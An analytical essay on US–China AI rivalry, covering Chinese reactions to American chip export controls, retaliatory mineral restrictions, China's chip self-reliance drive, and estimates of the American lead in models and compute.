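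Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, also noticed the first fear. He said that people in China had thought they might be catching up or even ahead before ChatGPT "shattered that perception" (The Washington Times, 2024). This is an informed outsider's impression, but it fits Zeng's account.

The second fear depends much less on the size of the gap. A government worried about what a chatbot might tell its citizens would still worry if American models were only a month ahead, and an American promise not to use AI for military purposes would not ease that worry. Chinese regulators require chatbots to avoid politically undesirable answers, according to CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*. They would probably do so whoever was ahead.

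The timing also makes it hard to tell whether Chinese anxiety about AI in 2023 came from the export controls, from ChatGPT or from both. The two together may have caused more anxiety than either alone, since the controls threatened China's supply of chips just as ChatGPT showed what large numbers of them could do.

### From blockade to dominance

Chinese commentators did not take the Trump administration's talk of dominance as a change in American aims, even when the administration loosened some rules. In *Future tech competition*, a *China Daily* article, Huang and Guo (2025) describe a move from blocking China's access to technology towards dominating world markets. Their evidence includes deals to supply Saudi Arabia with 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips and the United Arab Emirates with up to 500,000 chips a year. They think such sales tie the buyers to American technology and discourage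 them from investing in Chinese alternatives, which would make selling chips another way to contain China, alongside withholding them.

A decision in May 2025 supported their suspicion. The day after the two governments issued a joint statement on trade, the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American law, according to Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Ten days later CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, accused Washington of using export controls to extract concessions in other areas. This differs from the charge of containment because it implies that Washington could trade the controls away, rather than keep them as essential to its security.

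Little direct evidence shows how Chinese leaders understood the renewed sales of H20 and H200 chips. Lutnick had openly said that the aim was Chinese reliance on American technology. Beijing's restrictions on imports are consistent with concern about such reliance, but also with a wish to protect Huawei's market.

In July 2026 American officials threatened sanctions against Chinese companies for distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. China's commerce ministry called the threat "AI hegemonism". It also said that some Chinese models were already ahead in certain capabilities, and asked for more dialogue on AI. A ministry that wants to look strong will deny that China is far behind, so such statements are weak evidence of whether a large American lead frightens China's leaders.

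Ordinary internet users seem less convinced by official accounts. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compared how governments and internet users discussed DeepSeek, which had trained its model on Nvidia's H800 chips. American officials saw a leak in the export controls, while Chinese state media saw a failed blockade. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, celebrated the model but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software. People who post about AI do not represent the public as a whole, but the comparison shows that some Chinese readers recognised a dependence that state media played down.

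### Allies, Russia and countries in between

The Chinese reading of the policy also has support in an allied country. In *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, a study for a German think tank, Klumpp and Hensing (2024) conclude that the title phrase describes Biden's technology policy better than "small yard, high fence". They consider the goal reasonable from an American point of view and think the measures extended the American lead, though at a very high cost. A goal that alarms analysts in Shanghai can thus seem reasonable in Berlin, where people have less reason to fear American power.

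Some Europeans worried about their own industries instead. Zhao cites the trade economist Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, who suspected that the October rules were also meant to take technological and market advantages from Europe, for instance in the machines that print circuits onto chips. The Netherlands and Japan still joined the controls in 2023. Gu thought they did so under American pressure and urged China to keep working with their companies.

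Countries that buy from both the United States and China face a narrower choice. A Gulf state can buy many American chips, but the 2025 guidance on Huawei made it risky to install Chinese ones beside them. Few sources record what such governments think of the American goal of keeping a lead. Their purchases do not show it either, because a country may buy the best chips available while resenting the conditions.

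The same is true of Russia. Moscow had less to interpret, since Sullivan's speech had openly presented the controls on Russia as a way to weaken it.

### Did Beijing misread Washington?

The two governments' disagreement is partly about what "containment" means. The American official who denied containment in 2024 was comparing the policy with the Cold War, while Chinese officials use the term for any deliberate effort to hold back their country's development. Xi exaggerated by the American standard, because China's trade with the rest of the world was flourishing, as *People's Daily* itself boasted a month before his speech. But he was largely right about advanced chips if the Chinese definition is used. Former officials told the Carnegie Endowment that slowing China's technological progress was one of the policy's aims.

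Historians could show that Beijing misread the policy if they found records of American officials saying how large a lead would be enough, or rejecting a measure because it would mainly have hurt Chinese civilians. An American offer to relax the controls in return for verifiable limits on military use would also be evidence of a misreading. The H200 sales are weaker evidence because a different administration approved them for its own reasons.

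If records showed that American officials welcomed the damage to China's civilian economy, or planned to keep the controls even if China's armed forces posed no threat, they would confirm that Beijing had read the policy correctly. Applying the rules to the whole country does not prove either point, because officials who could not tell military buyers from civilian ones would have written the same rules.

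American treatment of friendly countries partly tests Beijing's separate claim about hegemony. The United States has subsidised chip factories at home but has not tried to stop Taiwan from making better chips, or the Netherlands from making the machines that every advanced chipmaker needs. This suggests that it objects more to being behind China than to being behind in a technology. The diffusion rule of January 2025 is evidence for Beijing's claim, because its limits would also have applied to many countries on good terms with Washington.

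## What did China do, and how much of it was a reaction?

China's actions are easier to establish than its leaders' beliefs. Since 2014, China has retaliated against American companies and buyers, worked to replace foreign chips with its own, and developed AI for its armed forces. The retaliation closely followed American steps. The drive for self-reliance began years before Sullivan's speech, though American pressure had made it much more urgent by then. Too little is public about China's military AI to show whether its development sped up after 2022.

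### Retaliation

According to Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, published in September 2022, Beijing had mostly held back from retaliating over export controls because it depended so heavily on foreign technology. Rhodium pointed out that the White House had not tested its assumption that this restraint would continue. For about seven months after the October 2022 rules, China did little more than protest and bring a case at the World Trade Organization, but then it began to retaliate.

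| Chinese step | American or allied step before it |
|---|---|
| **May 2023:** bars operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American maker of memory chips | The October 2022 rules; Dutch and Japanese plans in March 2023 to limit sales of chipmaking machines |
| **3 July 2023:** requires licences to export gallium and germanium | Dutch rules on chipmaking machines, 30 June |
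| **20 October 2023:** requires licences to export more kinds of graphite | Updated American chip rules, 17 October |
| **3 December 2024:** bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Further American chip rules, 2 December |
| **4 April 2025:** imposes tariffs and requires licences to export seven rare earths | American tariffs, 2 April |
| **9 October 2025:** extends the controls to five more rare earths and to some foreign goods containing Chinese ones | American restrictions on companies half owned by blacklisted firms, 29 September |

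From July 2023 onwards, each of these responses came within ten days of a foreign step. No ministry can design such measures that quickly, so China must have prepared them in advance. *China's Pushback Against the U.S* (Mankikar, 2025) describes how China built the legal tools: a list of "unreliable" foreign companies in 2019, an export control law in 2020 and a law against foreign sanctions in 2021. Xi had also told a Communist Party commission in April 2020 that China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on it, so that it could threaten to cut them off. American steps determined when China used these tools, but China had wanted them for some time.

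China chose materials that gave it leverage. It produced 98 percent of the world's gallium in 2023, and the seven rare earths go into magnets for electric cars and weapons.

In 2025 China and the United States each restricted exports partly in response to the other's restrictions. According to Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar whose account Geopolitechs translated, Washington restricted sales of ethane, chip-design software and aircraft technology to China soon after a tariff truce in May. Foreign media reported that Washington wanted to punish China for being slow to resume rare-earth exports. In London in June, China agreed to approve qualified exports and the United States agreed to lift several restrictions. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington had made any concession on its export controls in talks with Beijing.

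The truce did not last. On 12 September the United States blacklisted 23 more Chinese companies, and the next day China opened two trade investigations into American chips and chip policy. American officials said China's October rare-earth controls came "out of the blue". Cui calls them reciprocal because China had copied America's ownership rule and its practice of controlling goods made abroad. He is right about the order of events, but the two measures do not seem equal in weight, because many industries with no part in the dispute need rare earths.

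China has since eased some of the pressure. It suspended the October controls after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended a separate pause on mineral curbs aimed at the United States to 27 January, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). But exporters still need a licence for each sale of the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. Short extensions also let Beijing keep threatening to restore the controls during trade talks.

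Retaliation of this kind is clearly a reaction, but it is weak evidence of motive. A government might restrict minerals because it is frightened and wants to deter further action against it, or because it is confident and wants to win concessions.

### The chip drive before 2022

China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about $21 billion. In 2015 it announced Made in China 2025, an industrial plan whose technical roadmap called for Chinese products to replace most imports in key industries by 2025. In 2017 it released a national AI plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. None of these can have been a response to the goal Sullivan announced in 2022.

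CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that the turning point came in April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE's supply of American chips. This was punishment for ZTE, a large Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, breaking sanctions on Iran and then lying about it. Production stopped, and within months the company was close to bankruptcy. Trump rescued it at Xi's personal request.

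Chinese policy changed afterwards. That July the science ministry's newspaper began a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could deny to China, seven of them directly related to chips. Companies stockpiled far more chips and machinery than they needed. A second national chip fund, of $35 billion, followed in 2019, and the government directed subsidies towards replacing American suppliers even where other investments would have earned more. In 2020 Xi compared the urgency of technological independence to that of China's nuclear weapons programme.

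China's self-reliance drive began in 2014 as a mainly economic plan, and from 2018 it was also a security programme. The 2018 change looks much like the security dilemma, because an American measure with a limited purpose showed Chinese leaders that Washington could stop ZTE, one of their largest technology companies, within weeks. It differs from the security dilemma in that ZTE had broken the law.

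A senior American official told CSIS that, even before October 2022, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven" in its effort to remove American technology from its chip industry. If so, the new controls could not have provoked much more effort. But the official had an interest in thinking so, since it made the controls seem to have almost no downside, and a government that is already trying hard can still try harder.

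### What changed after 2022?

The national fund's third round, in May 2024, raised about $47.5 billion. It was the largest so far, but the second round had also been much larger than the first, so its size does not show that spending changed course in 2022. Local governments, tax relief and cheap loans also provide a great deal of support, and no public accounts separate what Beijing spent in reaction from what it would have spent anyway.

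Coordination and demand probably changed more than spending. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a "more unified, urgent, and technologically ambitious push", with more Chinese buyers for Chinese AI processors and chipmaking equipment. Before the controls, a Chinese data centre had little commercial reason to choose a local chip that was slower and harder to program than Nvidia's.

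Huawei, for example, announced its Ascend AI chips in October 2018, seven months before the United States blacklisted it and four years before the October 2022 rules. The controls did not create the product, but they removed its strongest competitor from the market and so gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win.

Beijing itself later began to keep Nvidia out. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip. Cui writes that Beijing had hoped for looser American controls until July or August, when it shifted its focus to the security of imported chips and protecting its own chipmakers.

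He connects the change to events in Washington. Some members of Congress wanted exported chips to carry tracking systems and a remote off switch. One member, John Moolenaar, proposed selling China only chips slightly better than its own best and keeping its total computing power below 10 percent of America's. These were only proposals, but a Chinese official who read them would have had reason to see permitted chips as a trap.

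In 2026 Beijing also kept out the H200 chips that were piling up in Hong Kong, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). But China was not solely responsible for the collapse in sales. ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling the chips to China on the same day it announced a committee to oversee its compliance with national security and export rules.

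By keeping out Nvidia's H200 chip, China is making its AI weaker for now in the hope of building a stronger chip industry. Either fear or protectionism could explain that choice.

### Military AI

China's military planners wanted AI well before the chip controls. Xi called for faster development of "intelligent" military capabilities at the Communist Party congress in October 2017, and the 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, meaning ones that rely on AI. This doctrine cannot be a reaction to the chip controls, but it could still be a reaction to American strength, because the Chinese military writers of those years were responding to the Third Offset Strategy and AlphaGo.

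China's military spending on AI is harder to trace. A Georgetown study of Chinese military contracts from 2020 roughly estimated it at more than $1.6 billion a year. The estimate covers only one period, and without a comparable figure for later years, nobody can tell whether spending rose faster after 2022.

Individual purchases show what the armed forces and their suppliers want. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the People's Liberation Army, bought H200 chips despite being on the American blacklist, according to procurement records described in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). When reporters asked about the purchase, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the case and objected to American blacklists in general, according to Global Times' *China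 opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

The university reportedly bought only several chips, too few to amount to a military build-up. But each government could take the purchase as proof of what it already believed. It supports the American argument that a seller cannot keep civilian chips away from military users, while China's foreign ministry treated the question as another example of suppression.

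### Do controls make China innovate more?

Controls meant to widen the lead may help narrow it if they push Chinese companies to invent substitutes. Researchers have measured this response several times and disagree, partly because they studied different controls.

The cleanest comparison comes from a 2007 rule. The United States had planned to restrict exports of 77 categories of dual-use goods to China but dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. In the first group, the value of restricted imports from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Research spending rose by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent, relative to the second group.

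The effect was larger still on Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, whose patent applications in related technologies rose by 361 percent, though from a low base. These suppliers had lost a foreign competitor, much as Huawei later did.

American officials chose which 18 goods to drop after considering each item's military usefulness, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it, so the choice was not random. China had also launched a long-term science plan in 2006 that favoured strategic technologies, so firms using the restricted goods might have received more state help anyway. The increase was concentrated among firms that the state did not own, which counts against this explanation. A bigger problem is that the 2007 goods were mostly easier to replace than the machines that make today's best chips.

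Studies of the American blacklist, the Entity List, are less encouraging for China. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners became, if anything, more likely to file patents.

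*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing a firm cut its revenue by 58 percent, its workforce by 33 percent and its assets by 36 percent. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so the firms shrank but did not generally fail.

Other studies disagree about research spending. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched firms using data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in spending after firms were added to the Entity List. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that research spending and patents rose among companies traded on China's stock exchanges. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, which also studied publicly traded companies, found that R&D intensity rose by 16.58 percent in the following year, partly because of government subsidies.

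R&D intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it can rise even when a company does less research. Suppose a firm spends $10 million on research and has sales of $100 million. If a blacklisting cuts its sales to $42 million and it halves its research budget to $5 million, its R&D intensity rises from 10 to about 12 percent.

Much of the disagreement disappears if controls hurt the firms they target and help those firms' Chinese suppliers. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in fields that supply the blacklisted fields and fell in fields that use the blacklisted fields' technology. Controls also reduce the flow of foreign ideas. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the restricted fields, compared with other fields.

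These studies mostly cover years before the October 2022 rules could have had much effect, and patents are a poor guide to whether a country can make an advanced chip. The studies support the view that controls stimulate substitution, but they do not show that substitution makes up for the loss.

Research on more recent events concerns open models, which anyone can download and adapt. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programmers copied projects related to large language models on the website GitHub around four American policy announcements between August 2022 and December 2024. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in China and 0.012 in the United States. Chinese research on using computing power efficiently also increased relative to American research after 2022.

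This pattern fits an effort to depend less on foreign systems, but the evidence is weak. The researchers inferred a programmer's country from the time of day, so some of the "Chinese" activity may have come from Europe or America. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 announcement, and programmers may have been responding to the release. One of the four events was the law subsidising American chipmaking, which did not itself cut off China's access to AI chips.

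### Would China have done it anyway?

Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim argued in *The innovation imperative* (2018) that a rising power has to innovate regardless of what other states do. It can grow for a while by copying foreign technology and using cheap labour, but as wages rise and it approaches the technological frontier, it needs new technology, which it may develop, buy or steal. The leading state then feels threatened and restricts access to its own technology, even if the rising power's main aim was to become richer.

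Long-term patent data support this. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to the research papers in which they had appeared. Chinese papers accounted for 1 percent of the matches in 2000 and 26 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 percent. China overtook the United States in 2021, the year before Sullivan's speech. The change is even clearer for ideas less than ten years old, for which China's share rose from 7 to 46 percent.

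Shared phrases are an indirect measure, and China's share partly reflects how many papers it now publishes. Even so, the controls cannot have started the trend, which began two decades earlier.

Domestic politics also drives spending. In 2020, China's central government told local governments to do all they could for the chip industry, and local officials had every reason to show they were obeying. CSIS found that much of the earlier money had been lost to waste and corruption. Funding that rewards loyalty or enriches insiders can grow quickly even when the foreign threat hasn't changed.

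Commercial competition often works against Beijing's push for self-reliance. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely with one another, and many would rather have Nvidia's chips than wait for better Chinese ones. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported in November that tighter American limits were causing them difficulty. Without government pressure, these companies would probably be less self-reliant than Beijing wants.

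Kennedy and Lim's argument explains why China wanted advanced chips, but it explains less well why Chinese companies stockpiled them after 2018 or why the government preferred a worse domestic chip to a better imported one. A country interested only in growth would have kept buying the best chips it could get while developing its own more gradually.

### Is China racing for the same prize?

Chinese government policy gives more attention to using AI across the economy than to building superintelligence, although Aschenbrenner and others assume that both countries are racing towards it. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It set no comparable date for superintelligence. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026, Xi called for open-source development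 and cooperation.

This emphasis may partly result from the American lead. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the Chinese focus on "other axes of progress" to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's priorities. A country short of chips will prefer small, cheap models and practical uses. If the shortage ended, China's ambitions might grow.

Beijing held back the H200 chips in Hong Kong, which is partial evidence of how it views the AI race. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would want as many good chips as possible immediately. Beijing seems either to doubt that the decisive moment is so close or to think that relying on American chips would be worse than reaching superintelligence late.

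But companies had wanted those chips, and their goals can differ from the government's. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company is pursuing artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The demand for H200s in late 2026 is consistent with such plans, though serving existing models to hundreds of millions of users also takes many chips. Under its 2017 plan, the government also wants China to be first in AI by 2030, though it has not defined first place as building a superintelligence.

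Different goals could make the rivalry less dangerous, because an American lead in the best models would not take away what Beijing most wants. They would reduce the danger less if Chinese leaders came to believe that those models would decide wars. The military university's purchase shows that some institutions already want advanced American hardware, but not that the leadership holds that belief.

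### Which actions fit a spiral?

Judged mainly by their timing, China's actions fall into three groups.

| Best explanation | Chinese actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Spiral** | Mineral controls since 2023; stockpiling and the search for weak points after 2018 | They followed particular American or allied steps, and China paused some of the mineral controls during truces. |
| **Fixed ambition** | The 2014 chip fund; Made in China 2025; the 2030 goal for AI; the long rise of Chinese science | They came before the main American controls and would have made sense without them. |
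| **Either** | Larger chip funds; Huawei's AI chips; limits on Nvidia imports; military AI | They extended existing plans, but American pressure gave China more reason to pursue them. |

An ambition can be fixed without being aggressive. Wanting a modern chip industry is normal for a large economy, and most of the actions in the middle row would also make sense for a country that planned never to attack anyone. China's wish to control Taiwan is better evidence of expansionism than any of its technology plans. The nuclear build-up is a separate case, and scholars also disagree about how much of it was a reaction.

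The evidence supports a spiral that began before the United States sought the largest possible lead. It was well under way by 2018, when the sliding scale was still official policy. The 2022 controls probably did more to speed up and coordinate China's effort than to change its direction. If Washington relaxed them now, Beijing might lift some mineral controls within weeks, but it would almost certainly keep building its own chips.

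## How large is the American lead?

In December 2026 the United States led China by a few months in publicly available models and by about seven to one in installed AI compute. China was ahead in some industrial uses of AI, and nobody has published a reliable comparison of military use. Estimates of the lead in models range from about three to nine months, mainly because researchers test different skills and count from different dates.

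### Models: three months or nine?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary models, which companies keep on their own servers. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a public proprietary model had first matched its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Anthropic's latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

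The size of the lead depends on the date used to measure it. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since, because no stronger open-weight model has appeared. Willison was already using the model over the internet on 23 October (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Measured to that date, the gap was 52 days.

Other tests put Chinese models further behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model on its index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap had averaged four months since January. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. In July, its *How Far Behind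 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Models improve unevenly, so a lead can be small in one skill and large in another. The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and this seems to have raised the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed ones.

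Kimi also looks weaker in real work than on a public test of coding agents, where Moonshot reported a score of 65.7 percent, less than a point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi came only 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) takes its figure from a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports 2.7 percent, from Stanford University. Stanford used scores from Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. On Arena's scale, 1,500 against 1,460 is a gap of 2.7 percent, which means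 people prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. Kimi's score on Raschka's index is about 8 percent below Fable 5.2's, a distance that American developers covered in less than three months.

The gap between open and closed models is also only a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as China's Kimi.

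### The models that nobody outside can test

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In a hypothetical case where the public gap is three months, the leading American company releases its models four months after finishing them, and its Chinese rival waits one month, the real gap is six months. If the Chinese company waits longer than the American one, the real gap is smaller than the public one.

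Nobody outside the companies knows how long these delays are, and they vary from model to model. A comparison of public models in April 2026 would have missed Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

Companies may also weaken a model before they release it. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working attacks before publishing its weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Even so, AISI found in December that the published model did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot's own staff may have used a version that did better.

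### Compute: two years or four?

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has roughly a seventh of the processing power of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Because Huawei's chips are both fewer and weaker, their total processing power is about 4 percent of that of Nvidia's chips, the same figure that Anthropic's policy paper cites.

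China's share of installed compute is larger, because Chinese companies also own many Nvidia chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, similarly puts the ratio at about seven to one in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

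The amount of computing capacity the world adds is doubling every nine months. If installed capacity grows at the same rate, the sevenfold gap equals about 25 months of growth. By this rough calculation, the United States is about two years ahead in installed compute, but it is only three to nine months ahead in public models. Somala and Bye put Huawei about four years behind Nvidia in chip design and output, and expect it to stay that far behind until 2030.

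Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, provide a partial check using satellite pictures. They counted the cooling units at one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, to estimate how much power the servers could use, then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill the buildings. They estimated that the site's working chips were equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the highest.

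A chip's location is a poor guide to who uses it. ServerNews reported in October that Chinese companies would have remote access to foreign computing power equal to about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's entire output for 2026 would equal about 750,000 H100s, counting each chip as half an H100. If both estimates are right, China gets more computing power from foreign data centres than Huawei adds in a year. The forecast for 2027 came before Washington's November rule on remote access, which is meant to cut off much of this supply.

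Chinese laboratories have less compute than American ones partly because of export controls and partly because they have less money. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings.

Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's rapid expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the American lead in data centres fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit construction.

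### Use in the economy and the armed forces

Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts China ahead in industrial robot installations, patents and publications. These measures are often cited as evidence of AI use, but many industrial robots repeat fixed movements with little or no AI, and patents and publications measure research rather than use. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) describes survey results that were favourable to Chinese AI in the physical world, such as in robots and factories. Surveys like this come closer to measuring use, though firms differ in what they call AI.

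According to Wang, American laboratories can earn far more revenue. Revenue is also a poor measure of use, because a company can run a downloaded Chinese model without paying its developer. The two leads can even work against each other. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind the American advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

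The public evidence on military use of AI consists mostly of single cases. For example, the American Enterprise Institute quotes a claim that Iran attacked American forces with weapons "powered by Chinese AI technology". Even if the claim is true, it does not show how well the weapons worked or how China's forces compare with America's.

Hacking tests come closest to comparing models' military value. In a controlled test that Epoch reported in November, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. This was probably easier than finding new flaws, as Mythos Preview had done seven months earlier, because a fix points to the flaw. Testing a model also cannot measure whether an army has learned to use it.

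### What did DeepSeek prove?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem before answering. The following month, R1 matched the best American model by Stanford's measure.

Later assessments disagree about how close R1 was. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Raschka's index puts R1 130 days behind at its release, further behind than Kimi was in November 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that R1 had not been put to economically valuable use, unlike GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. R1 seems to have come close on the tests of its day but not to have been as useful for work.

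DeepSeek was also a poor test of the controls, because Nvidia could legally sell its H800 chips to China until October 2023. It has since become clearer that the controls slowed China's progress in chips much more than its progress in models. Huawei's manufacturer cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's can, because China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Somala and Bye doubt that Chinese substitutes will arrive before 2030. Chinese laboratories have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier by using compute efficiently and finding other ways to access American chips and models. They might be closer still without the controls, but nobody has measured by how much.

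### How a lead shrinks

Any rival with enough time and compute can reproduce published methods. Distillation takes more effort because a company has to collect many of a leading model's answers. This lets it copy some of the model's abilities without repeating all the research behind them, but only if it has access to the model.

A country can steal models that have not been released. *Why America Wins* explains the AI Futures Project's forecast scenario, in which China steals American methods and finished model weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks compute. This is a forecast, but the reasoning is plausible. Stolen weights give a country one finished model, and it still needs chips to run that model widely and to develop the next one.

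*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) attributes China's closeness to the frontier to smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in nearby countries, and distillation. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block all three, and Parekh expects the American lead, now three to six months, to grow to nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. If these channels close, the next year will test the export controls better than DeepSeek did. If Chinese models still stay three months behind, compute matters less than supporters of the controls think.

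### Could the lead grow by itself?

AI now helps to develop AI, so a company with better models may improve them faster. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic based on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

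Suppose, for example, that an American laboratory is three months ahead of a Chinese rival, then doubles its rate of progress while the rival's stays the same. After a year, the American laboratory has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the Chinese one 12, so the gap has grown from three months of progress to 15. But the Chinese laboratory's model matches one the American laboratory had only seven and a half months earlier. When the leader speeds up, a lead measured in calendar months understates how far apart the models are.

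Chinese laboratories may also speed up by using AI in their own research, though they have less compute for it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies two further advantages for closed laboratories, which can train directly on feedback from their users and use revenue to fund more investment.

### A loud goal and a narrow gap

Measured by public models, the American lead is too small to bring the benefits its supporters hope for. Even nine months would fall well short of the one to two years that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic have in mind, and Anthropic thinks the opportunity to secure such a lead may not last. A Chinese company that can match an American model within a few months has little reason to give up. Yet Washington has promised to keep the largest lead it can and then called for dominance, and such a goal can alarm Beijing long before the lead itself discourages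 anyone.

The two governments may also focus on different measurements, and each can cite sound evidence for its fear that it is losing. Officials in Washington can look at models and conclude that China is about to overtake the United States. Samm Sacks, an American scholar of Chinese technology, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in September 2026 (Chan and Castillo 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). Officials in Beijing can look at compute, see a gap of seven to one and expect to fall further behind once AI does most of the research.

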